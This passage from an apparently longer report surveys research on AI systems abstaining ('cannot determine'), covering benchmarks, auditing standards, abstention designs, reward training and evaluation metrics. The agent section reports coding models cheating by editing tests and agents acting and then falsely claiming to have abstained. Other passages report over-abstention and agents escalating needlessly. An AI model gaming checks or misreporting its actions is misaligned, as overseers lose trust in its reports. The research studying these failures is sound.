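Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, left that judgement to the model. They built 2,500 pairs of invented records on subjects such as grant eligibility and drug warnings. The records in each pair came with the same question and listed the same facts, and differed only in the description of what the record covered. One question was whether a conference had published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. The record listed three titles, none of which matched. The right answer was "certified negative", the study's term for a "no" that the record supports, if the titles came from the conference's "master index", and "unknown" if they came from its "highlights digest". In half of the pairs, the second record was partial, like the digest, and in the other half it was complete but for the wrong scope, such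 as another period or group.

The table gives two error rates for each of three fairly small models. The first is the share of "unknown" cases in which the model wrongly answered "no". The second, false abstention, is the share of cases supporting a "no" in which it answered "unknown".

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
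| Rule: "no" only if the record is complete for the question | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule, and "unknown" if uncertain | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| Rule, then a second look at the answer | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |

Several prompts reduced one error but increased the other. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" if uncertain halved its unsupported "no" answers but more than doubled its false abstentions. A second look reduced Qwen's unsupported "no" answers further and increased its false abstentions further, but it made Haiku and Gemma more likely to answer "no". A developer who measured only unsupported "no" answers would choose the second look for Qwen, even though Qwen would then answer "unknown" on 42% of the files that were good enough to answer from.

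Step-by-step reasoning did better than the rule alone. It cut Gemma's unsupported "no" answers from 45% to 25% without adding false abstentions. In the other two models, it cut false abstentions with little change in unsupported "no" answers.

Wording had a large effect that the overall rates don't show. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models got both records right in 95% to 100% of the complete and partial pairs when the text made the coverage plain, for example by stating that this was the complete list. When only the type of source implied the coverage, as with "master index" and "highlights digest", they got both right in 6% to 15%. They usually recognised the complete source but treated the partial one as complete too. The researchers set the correct answers, and the study has no human comparison, so people might also disagree about a source such as an "activity feed".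 But the models did about as badly on the "highlights digest", which is hard to mistake for a full list.

Records with the wrong scope were easier than partial ones. Without the rule, Haiku got both answers right in 69% of the pairs with a wrong-scope record and 26% of those with a partial one. Min and colleagues also found wrong-scope records easier when they used real conference proceedings. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Haiku correctly answered "unknown" for 98% of the lists that covered only one of the two collections in the question, but for 28% of the lists with some titles left out.

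In another version of the test, the models wrote down what the question covered and what the record covered before deciding whether the record was complete. When they decided wrongly, the first mistake was most often in describing the record (45% to 72% of errors, depending on the model), so clear labels on records may help more than further instructions about caution. Warnings inside a document can also help. The summary at the top of a US drug label includes a statement that it doesn't contain all the information needed to use the drug. Given these summaries, and using the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the three models correctly answered "unknown" 85% to 100% of the time.

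### When the system gathers its own evidence

An accident investigator has a harder task, because they start with incomplete evidence and must decide what else to request, then whether they have enough to name a cause. Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, built 731 such cases from official reports on aircraft, rail, shipping and chemical accidents and vehicle defects, and from server failures at an internet company. The system sees a few items of evidence and a list of neutral titles for the rest. It can request items for up to 15 turns, then either closes the case with a cause or leaves it open and names what is missing.

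In one case, a small aircraft failed to climb and hit trees. A test after the accident found one weak cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that the precise reason for the low compression could not be determined, but still closed the case.

The main test used 64 cases based on official reports. The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-9B in two stages, first on examples of good investigations and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correctly deciding whether to close a case.

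| System | Closed, of 23 cases with an official cause | Left open, of 41 cases without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 81% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on examples | 45% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then reinforcement learning | 81% | 85% |
| Rule that looks only at which body investigated | 78% | 88% |

In the last row, a rule that uses no evidence did about as well as the best trained model, which makes the other rows hard to interpret. The rule did well because most of the aviation and vehicle-defect cases ended without an identified cause, while most cases from the other investigation boards ended with one.

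To deal with this, Bi and colleagues took the 23 cases with an official cause and deleted the items that supported the conclusion. For comparison, they deleted the same number of other items from a second copy of the cases. A system that follows the evidence should close far fewer cases in the first set. Gemini closed 93% of them, compared with 100% of the second set, and the untrained Qwen closed 87% compared with 93%. After training on examples, Qwen showed a much larger difference, closing 26% compared with 52%. Reinforcement learning improved its decisions overall but narrowed the difference (61% compared with 77%), so some of the gain may have come from recognising the type of case. With only 23 cases, the sizes of these differences are uncertain, and in some cases the remaining evidence may have been enough to support the conclusion.

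Finding the cause and knowing whether the evidence establishes it were different skills. Gemini named the right cause in 84% of cases, but GPT-6 Sol, which judged the answers, found that 91% of them treated something the evidence only suggested as established. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, put that figure at 55%. Training Qwen on examples barely changed how often it found the right cause (54% before, 56% after), but the share of its answers that GPT-6 Sol judged overstated fell from 97% to 35%. The examples of open cases were essential, since a version trained without them never left a case open.

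Prompts did not achieve this. When prompted to alternate between reasoning and requesting evidence, the untrained Qwen left open 32% of the undetermined cases, up from 19%, but closed only 64% of the cases with an official cause, down from 81%.

### What auditors do when evidence is missing

Financial auditors have long had a formal way to report that they cannot reach a conclusion. *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), distinguishes accounts that are wrong from accounts that the auditor could not check. In both cases, the opinion depends on whether the problem is material and whether it is pervasive. A problem is material if it is large enough to matter to readers, and pervasive if, for example, it affects many parts of the accounts or a substantial proportion of them.

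| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A disclaimer of opinion is the auditor's "cannot determine". In a qualified opinion for lack of evidence, the auditor approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of the missing evidence. Most of the AI tests above have no equivalent of the qualified opinion. If the Northgate file were complete apart from one small branch, the most useful output would be "no payments found, except that the branch's records are missing", but a system limited to "yes", "no" and "unknown" can't give that answer.

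The standard requires the auditor to do more than choose the right label. An auditor who lacks a piece of evidence must first consider whether other procedures could supply it, as bank statements might in the Northgate example. If managers are blocking access, the auditor must ask them to stop and, if they refuse, normally inform those who oversee them. If the possible effects are pervasive and no other evidence is available, the auditor must withdraw from the audit where that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. Before issuing a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, the auditor must share the reasons and planned wording with the company's overseers, who may then produce the missing evidence. The Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), also refers to a duty to alert the authorities if an auditor might refuse to give an opinion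 on a public-interest entity, a category that includes listed companies.

The report must explain why the evidence was unavailable and describe any other problems the auditor knows about. It must say that the auditor "was engaged to audit" the accounts, not that the auditor audited them. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole generally cannot approve individual parts of them in the same report, because readers might take that as reassurance about the rest. In the US, PCAOB's *AS 3105* adds that an auditor must not use a disclaimer to avoid reporting errors already found. An AI system would break the equivalent rule if it answered "cannot determine" when the file contains a payment to Northgate.

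Auditors must also check whether a record is as complete as the company claims. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, an auditor who relies on information produced by the company must test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls meant to ensure them. For the Northgate file, that could mean comparing the total of the listed payments with the money that left the bank account. PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) lists such testing among the common areas of deficiency in its 2021 and 2022 inspections of audit firms. *ClosureBench* and *When Absence Is Evidence* take the description of the record as true, so a high score on either would not show that a system can detect a ledger with a false heading.

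Requiring reasons would also reveal a weakness in Qwen, the more cautious of the two trained models. After training on examples, it named the specific missing evidence in only 32% of the cases it left open. Gemini described the missing evidence much better when it left a case open, but it closed 17 of the 41 cases in which the official investigators had not determined a cause.

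## Building the option into a system

A developer can build abstention into a system by listing "cannot determine" among the permitted answers in the prompt, training the model to abstain, or adding a gate outside the model that releases or withholds its answer. The user may see the same words in all three cases, but each design gives a certifier different things to examine.

Schuster distinguishes attached from merged abstention. In an attached system, one part predicts and another part, such as an outside gate, rejects. The rejecting part can run before the prediction, which suits inputs unlike the training data, or after it, which suits inputs that fit more than one answer. In a merged system, a single predictor chooses between the ordinary answers and abstention in one step, and it must be trained to abstain. A model given an abstention option in its prompt works like a merged system,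 but it may never have been trained to abstain.

### One file through three designs

Take the Northgate file headed "Supplier payments, 2025: sample for review", which shows no payment to the banned supplier but supports only "cannot determine".

**An option in the prompt.** Software sends the model a prompt containing the question, the file and an instruction to reply "yes", "no" or "cannot determine", then stores the reply. Anyone can read the prompt, and the developer can freeze its wording. But if the reply is "no", the record doesn't show whether the model overlooked the word "sample" or gave it too little weight. The wording needs as much testing as program code, because adding one line made Moon's models abstain on most questions. If the developer rents the model from another company, that company may withdraw the version the certifier tested.

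A developer can train a model to abstain by giving it many complete and partial files and rewarding the right output for each. In use, the model receives a file and a question, and its parameters determine whether it replies "cannot determine". The developer can freeze those parameters, and a certifier can confirm that the product still uses them. The certifier can also inspect the training examples and rewards, but the model has no abstention threshold to read or adjust. If a regulator asks for more caution, the developer usually has to train a new model and test it again.

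**An outside gate.** The model answers "no", and the gate runs two checks. The first estimates the probability that the answer is right at 0.97, which passes a threshold of 0.95. The second compares the heading with the question, finds the word "sample", and fails. The gate withholds the answer and records both results. The heading check could have run before the model did, but running both checks gives a fuller record and shows why a confidence score isn't enough here, as Wagner's results would suggest. A certifier can replay the stored answers and scores at another threshold without running the model again.

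The table compares the designs. It is design reasoning, as no study has taken all three through certification.

| Design | What to freeze | What to test | What a certifier can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option in the prompt | Prompt, model version, settings | Several wordings, with and without the option | The prompt and the replies |
| Trained abstention | Model parameters | False answers and false abstentions at the model's fixed coverage | Training examples, rewards and replies |
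| Outside gate | Model, checks, threshold, calibration data | Each check alone, then the whole system at several thresholds | The withheld answer, its score and the failed check |

A product can combine these designs, but a gate can only withhold more answers, so it can't recover one when the model itself abstains.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess because most tests give no credit for abstaining. If a model has a 20% chance of answering correctly, a guess earns 0.2 points on average under right-or-wrong grading, while "I don't know" earns nothing. They prove that abstaining is never the best reply under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

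Suppose that two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and, on average, scores 70 with 30 wrong answers. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the second model higher. If each wrong answer lost a point, the first would rank higher, with 60 points to the second's 40.

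Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers simply as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, may still rate "I don't know" below a reply that contains a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because adding a separate honesty test would do little while developers compete on the existing ones. Some human exams, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, penalise wrong answers.

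Grading is one cause of false answers. Another is that models first learn from large collections of text, where some facts are too rare to learn reliably. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training.

The benchmark survey shows that an incentive to guess exists, but not how much it affects models. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They trained three models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, using either a right-or-wrong reward or one that penalised errors, and scored all the models with a penalty of 0.6 or 0.8 for each error. The models trained with penalties did better on both sets of questions, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. Some advantage was likely because they were scored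 under the rule they had trained on, but the result fits the argument. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also reports that right-or-wrong rewards often make confidence less accurate and increase wrong answers on other kinds of problems.

### Rewards with three outcomes

A developer can instead train a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 4 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. If it has a 90% chance of being right on three of ten training questions and a 20% chance on the other seven, it should answer the three and abstain on the seven.

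| Behaviour | Average reward per question |
|---|---|
| Answer all ten | −1.95 |
| Abstain on all ten | 0 |
| Answer the three easy ones, abstain on the rest | +0.15 |

In reinforcement learning, the model tries several replies to each question, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Selective abstention earns the most reward here, but the model can get 1.95 of the 2.10 points of improvement by abstaining on every question, without learning to tell easy questions from hard ones.

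Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how training can get stuck on abstaining. Their analysis requires that answering everything loses points on average, that abstaining is a separate action, and that decisions on different questions depend on a shared, limited internal signal. Under these conditions, discouraging answers to hard questions also discourages answers to easy ones.

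Once the model almost never answers, it gets little feedback that answering the easy questions would earn a reward. If p is the probability of answering, each correction is proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should pull the model back towards answering, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training appears to be working.

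The researchers reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, using 500 factual questions that it could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from almost 1 to below 0.01. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. In a single run, a larger version with 7 billion parameters collapsed just as quickly but began answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

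The training algorithm can also change the penalty without the developer noticing. A common method, GRPO, rescales the rewards within each group of sampled replies. If a group has seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's reward becomes −2.65, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. A right answer in its place would get +2.65. When answers are this rare, the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer intended a threshold of 80%.

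TruthRL and TIAR, two methods for training models to abstain, reduced false answers without collapse. Che and colleagues point out that both used a penalty of 1, and that answering every question may not have lost points on their training questions. But the 14-billion-parameter model that Terven and colleagues trained still answered about 28% to 46% of the questions in TriviaQA, even though the original model had lost points by answering. Che and colleagues made the choice to answer or abstain depend on the first word of the reply and did not test abstentions in free wording, so it is unclear how common collapse is in ordinary training. A developer can watch for it by tracking coverage on questions the model is known to answer correctly.

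One approach is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, c. Its reward is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and 1 − c² for a wrong one, a form of the Brier score. With a confidence of 0.9, for example, it earns 0.99 if the answer is right and 0.19 if it is wrong. The best strategy is to report the true probability that the answer is right. The model also needs a separate reward for being right. Without one, a model that is right 40% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.4 would earn 0.76 on average, but it could earn 1 by always answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence.

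With this combined reward, the small model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The researchers used a probe to read the model's confidence from its internal activity, so the experiment doesn't show that the same training works for confidence stated in words. The threshold applies only after training, which makes this an outside gate.

### Trained abstention compared with confidence filters

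A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right can't be compared directly with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident answers. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore compared methods at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions answered. They used three models with seven or eight billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

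The table gives the average error rate among answered questions. Each row compares a method of abstention training with two filters set to the same coverage. Both filters use a probe trained to recognise right answers.

| Abstention training method | Model trained to abstain | Original model with filter | Model trained for accuracy, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
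| TruthRL, standard reward | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TruthRL was the only method that beat a filter on the original model. At fixed coverage, it could do so by answering better or by choosing better which questions to withhold, and Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects. The original model would have got 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL withheld wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a filter that sampled several answers and compared their meanings, and 59.5% for a simple filter based on token probabilities. TruthRL's advantage over the stronger filter therefore came from better answers, which accounted for most of the apparent gain from abstention training.

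For the last column, the researchers trained the models only to answer correctly, then added the filter. Across three versions of TruthRL's reward, the error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's. The whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B, and the other two models did slightly worse than with TruthRL. The two methods are closer to a tie on errors, but the filter clearly gives operators more control over coverage. They can set it to any coverage, whereas changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 moved coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

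Accuracy training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, and the researchers had to refit the probe afterwards. A certificate for a gate should therefore specify the model version the gate was fitted to, and an update to the model should trigger a new test.

Terven and colleagues compared the approaches in Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. They used reinforcement learning to train four variants, each three times. They also trained a separate selector to judge whether a proposed answer is right, using 8,000 graded answers from the original model. The baseline was a calibrated filter that used the original model's judgement of its own answers.

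| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: error rate | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Best variant trained to abstain | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Original model with learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector let the system answer more questions with fewer errors than the original filter did. Comparisons between the reinforcement-learning variants were inconclusive because results varied so much between runs. One difficulty is that raising the threshold lowers the reward for right and wrong answers equally, so the model can learn about the threshold only when the sampled replies to a question include an abstention.

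The selector was trained and calibrated only on TriviaQA, and it didn't transfer well to NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. Only 57% of its answers on NQ-Open were right, below both thresholds, so always abstaining would have scored higher. Some correct answers were marked wrong because they were worded differently, but correcting a sample of the grades by hand did not establish that the selector beat always abstaining on NQ-Open.

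For a certified product, these studies support training the model to answer well and leaving abstention to an outside gate. The results come from short factual questions and models of up to 14 billion parameters, so they may not hold for larger models or for cases like Northgate, where the difficulty lies in the evidence.

### What the output should contain

A record for the Northgate case that serves both users and auditors could look like this:

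| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Cannot determine |
| Reason code | RECORD_INCOMPLETE |
| Missing item | Full list of supplier payments for 2025 |
| Withheld answer | No |
| Score and threshold | 0.97, threshold 0.95: passed |
| Failed check | Heading says "sample" |
| Versions | Model, prompt, gate and calibration data |
| Next step | Ask the company for the full list |
| Run again when | The full list arrives |

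The case for the complete record is based on design reasoning. Several studies use some of its fields, but none tested whether users or auditors do better with the complete record.

Separate reason codes are the best supported part of the design. *KernelAudit* (2026), which examines the checking of AI-written programs for graphics chips, sorts 445 inconclusive entries by cause. Limits in the reference used for comparison accounted for 132, timeouts for 51, and a missing program or syntax error for another 51. Only the last group points to a fault in the submitted program, which a single "inconclusive" label would have hidden. Crashes and timeouts should also have their own codes.

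The reason code should come from the check that failed. A confidence score below the threshold shows that an answer is doubtful but can't identify which document is missing. Asking the model to explain is risky, because models' explanations in the "Unknown" experiments usually attributed their own failures to the question. The system should also check the file before telling the user that an item is missing, or it may request something it already has.

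If a system keeps the answers its gate withholds, an auditor can find cases where the gate made the result worse. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes a system that separates "not supported" from "not evaluable" and requires a quotation as evidence. Its gate changed 21 verdicts to "decision basis incomplete", although 19 had matched the expected verdict. In one case, the notes stated that a doctor had not performed the billed examination. The model correctly reported the contradiction but supplied no quotation, so the gate changed a justified "not supported" to "not evaluable". The log preserved the original verdict and the reason for the change.

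The opposite conversion, from "cannot determine" to "no", can happen after the AI system has finished. Suppose a company's payment software has a field, "banned supplier paid", that accepts only true or false and defaults to false. An abstention leaves the field at false, which a manager later reads as a clean result. The field needs a third value, and so does every report and total that uses it. A tester can send a known abstention through the whole chain and check what the last user sees. This advice is also design reasoning, though *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) follows the same principle by storing each abstention with its reason, so an auditor can tell a withheld answer from a missing value. *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (2026) recommends preserving unknown states and reporting abstentions separately.

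The user needs a short explanation of why the system abstained, not the whole log. The tax system in *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) gives its reason in plain language and may show the most relevant passages it found. For Northgate, a useful message would be: "The file contains only a sample of the 2025 payments. None of those went to Northgate, but we need the full list to answer."

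### Agents that can stop and ask for help

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools to edit files, run programs or make bookings. It may already have changed something by the time it discovers that the task is impossible.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave coding models tasks whose automated tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. The prompt already told the models to stop and explain if they found such a contradiction. When the researchers also let them end the task by submitting "flag_for_human_intervention", GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

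*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in newer models. It blocked otherwise solvable coding tasks, for example by making the source files read-only. When only outside help could remove the block, the eight models had enough evidence to know this after an average of 7.5 steps, but 34.0% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. Adding a tool called "escalate_to_human", with instructions for using it, cut that share to 6.7%. The share of runs with an unsafe request, such as guessing a password, after the model had enough evidence fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The models could already end a task by reporting their work as unverified, so the improvement did not come merely from having a way to finish.

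The tool also caused some false abstentions. In ten runs, agents asked for help with a temporary fault that a retry would have cleared. Nine of these involved GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable tasks fell from 70% to 64%. Qwen3-Coder 30B underused the tool, calling it in only 20% of the runs that needed outside help. The researchers gave this model a monitor that checked for signs of a block and prompted the agent to review its options. In a separate test, the monitor raised requests for help from 16% to 43%. Once the researchers' software removed the block, the agent completed 22% of the repairs, up from 8%.

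A request for help should state what blocked the agent, what it has already done, what help it needs and when it can resume. Chen and colleagues found that almost all requests described the block and the help needed, but 36% gave an incomplete account of the agent's own progress. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the requests, including its own, without knowing which model wrote them. If the account is incomplete, the next person would have to work out which changes the agent had saved and tested. A form with a required field for progress might fix much of this problem.

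Stopping is less useful if the agent has already caused harm. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, one that the agent should complete and one that it should decline or question. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs. On the tasks that called for abstention, agents stopped without explaining why in 17.8% of runs. In another 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed to have abstained. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

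An agent's gate therefore has to run before any action that is hard to undo. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes one for tasks such as paying staff bonuses and managing databases. It checks that the request includes every required detail, then checks the current state of the system, retrying up to five times if necessary. Finally, a separate language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user has authorised the action. A certifier can test the first two checks like ordinary software, but the last depends on a model's judgement, so its error rate has to be measured separately.

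## Measuring abstention and counting cases without a result

Testing a system that can abstain produces five kinds of outcome. The system can answer an answerable question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain. On an unanswerable question it can abstain or give a false answer. Nearly every published abstention score is a ratio of these counts, but scores with the same name sometimes have different denominators in different studies.

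### The basic table

Suppose that an invented test has 60 answerable and 40 unanswerable questions, with these results.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 45 | 5 | 10 | 60 |
| Unanswerable | Not possible | 12 | 28 | 40 |

The main rates follow from those counts.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Answers ÷ all questions | 62/100 = 62% |
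| Abstention rate | Abstentions ÷ all questions | 38/100 = 38% |
| Selective risk | Wrong answers ÷ all answers | 17/62 = 27% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | Right answers ÷ answerable questions | 45/60 = 75% |
| Abstention on answerable questions | Abstentions on these ÷ answerable questions | 10/60 = 17% |
| Abstention recall | Abstentions on unanswerable questions ÷ unanswerable questions | 28/40 = 70% |
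| Abstention precision | Abstentions on unanswerable questions ÷ all abstentions | 28/38 = 74% |

*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2025) proposed a table of this kind for language models. It uses "precision" for the share of answers that are right (here 45/62, or 73%), which differs from abstention precision. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds wrong answers on answerable questions to the denominator of abstention recall, so the 70% in the table would become 28/45, or 62%. Recall figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

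An abstention on an answerable question is a false abstention only if the system could have answered correctly, and the table doesn't show whether it could. Kim and Jung addressed this by first checking that a model could solve each question. Abstention precision also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the same system faced 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable questions and abstained on each kind at the same rate as before. It would abstain on 15 of the 90 and 7 of the 10, and its abstention precision would fall from 74% to 32%. In many benchmarks half the questions are unanswerable, so their precision figures are higher than a system would achieve in a product whose users mostly ask answerable ones.

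### Why one rate misleads

Wilcox and colleagues tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research. Each question had a correct answer, three wrong ones and the option "I abstain from answering". In a second version, a fourth wrong answer replaced the correct one. Every model answered each version three times at high reasoning effort. The overall score below is the share of all responses that were right, counting abstention as right only when the correct answer was missing. The last row is a calculation added for comparison.

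| Model | Abstained, correct answer listed | Abstained, correct answer removed | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 54.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 45.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 32.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 29.8% |
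| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 26.6% |
| Always abstaining | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically clear for just two models, Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra abstained almost as often when the correct answer was present, so the "removed" column alone overstates how well it notices a missing answer. The overall score has a similar weakness, since a program that always abstains would beat seven of the eight models. That program would also beat all eight on the abstention F1-score, which combines precision and recall. It would get 0.67 by the formula that Wilcox and colleagues use, while Astra got 0.62. Abstention precision gives the opposite ranking. Terra scored 100% because it never abstained when the correct answer was listed, although it missed nearly every case where abstention was right.

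Astra's caution was more sensible than it looks from the 63% alone. The published rates imply that when the correct answer was listed and Astra answered, it was right about nine times in ten. Terra answered everything and was right about half the time. Astra therefore probably abstained on many questions it would have got wrong, though confirming this would require forcing it to answer them. The questions are also less reliable than those in an expert-checked test, because other language models wrote and checked them and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

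A model can abstain at about the right rate but on the wrong cases. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. One version of Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 82.4% of a set of maths problems and was able to solve 81.8% of the set, but only 79.0% of its decisions were right. This was slightly worse than attempting every problem, which would have been the right decision 81.8% of the time. A version trained by reinforcement learning made the right decision 87.8% of the time.

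### The risk–coverage curve

Changing the threshold changes both coverage and selective risk, so one pair of figures describes a system at only one setting. To see all the settings, a tester makes the system answer every case and sorts the answers from most to least confident. The tester then calculates the error rate among the most confident 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100%. Plotting these error rates against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve.

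In the example of 1,000 cases, the curve passes through an error rate of 2% at 85% coverage and ends at 8% at full coverage. If the confidence scores were useless, the curve would be flat at about 8%. If they were perfect, all 920 right answers would rank above the 80 wrong ones, and the error rate would stay at zero until coverage reached 92%. The error rate at full coverage depends only on how accurate the system's answers are, while the rest of the curve also depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

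Curves for two systems can cross. A rival system might make 70 errors on all 1,000 cases, including 34 on the 850 it is most confident about. Its error rate would be lower than the first system's at full coverage (7% against 8%) but higher at 85% coverage (4% against 2%). Researchers often reduce the curve to the area beneath it, which makes ranking easy but gives weight to levels of coverage that nobody would use. A clinic that needs results for at least 85% of its patients should compare systems at 85% coverage.

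The curve requires a confidence score for every case. A model that abstains in its own words produces only one point on the curve, so Zhang and colleagues set their filters to the same coverage as the trained models before comparing the two.

### AbstentionBench and later results

*AbstentionBench*, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in June 2025, contains 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. The researchers shortlisted 82 existing datasets and kept those in which at least some questions call for abstention. They also made new unanswerable questions in maths and science by deleting the background from solvable problems. For example, "A baker makes 30 loaves and sells 18. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?"

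The researchers focus on abstention recall because precision was generally high. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger Llama models did barely better than smaller ones.

The best-known finding is that extra training in reasoning through a problem before answering can make a model worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were 24% worse at abstaining on average, and they were worse even in maths and science, which this training emphasises. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Its written reasoning often included expressions of doubt before a definite final answer, and in some cases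 it made up the missing information.

The researchers suspect that rewarding correct final answers makes models abstain less. They tested the Tülu 3 models, whose developers published a version from each stage of training, and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewards checkable answers. Reasoning itself is a less likely cause. Changing how much o1 reasoned gave mixed results. When Madhusudhan and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to reason step by step, with no extra training, its abstention rate on unanswerable questions about South Indian classical music rose from 33% to 67%, while its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 48% to 40%.

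Later training experiments also suggest that the reward affects whether models abstain. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the improvement in its title. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave small Qwen3 models full reward for a right answer, partial reward for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer. They also changed the training objective to keep the models from abstaining on everything. On problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, wrong answers fell from 79.1% of all problems to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

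The 8.9% is a share of all problems, including the many on which the model abstained. Before the change, the model solved at most 20.9% of the problems, so afterwards it solved at most 17.8%. At least a third of the answers it still gave were therefore wrong. The training removed most of the errors, but users still couldn't rely on the answers they received.

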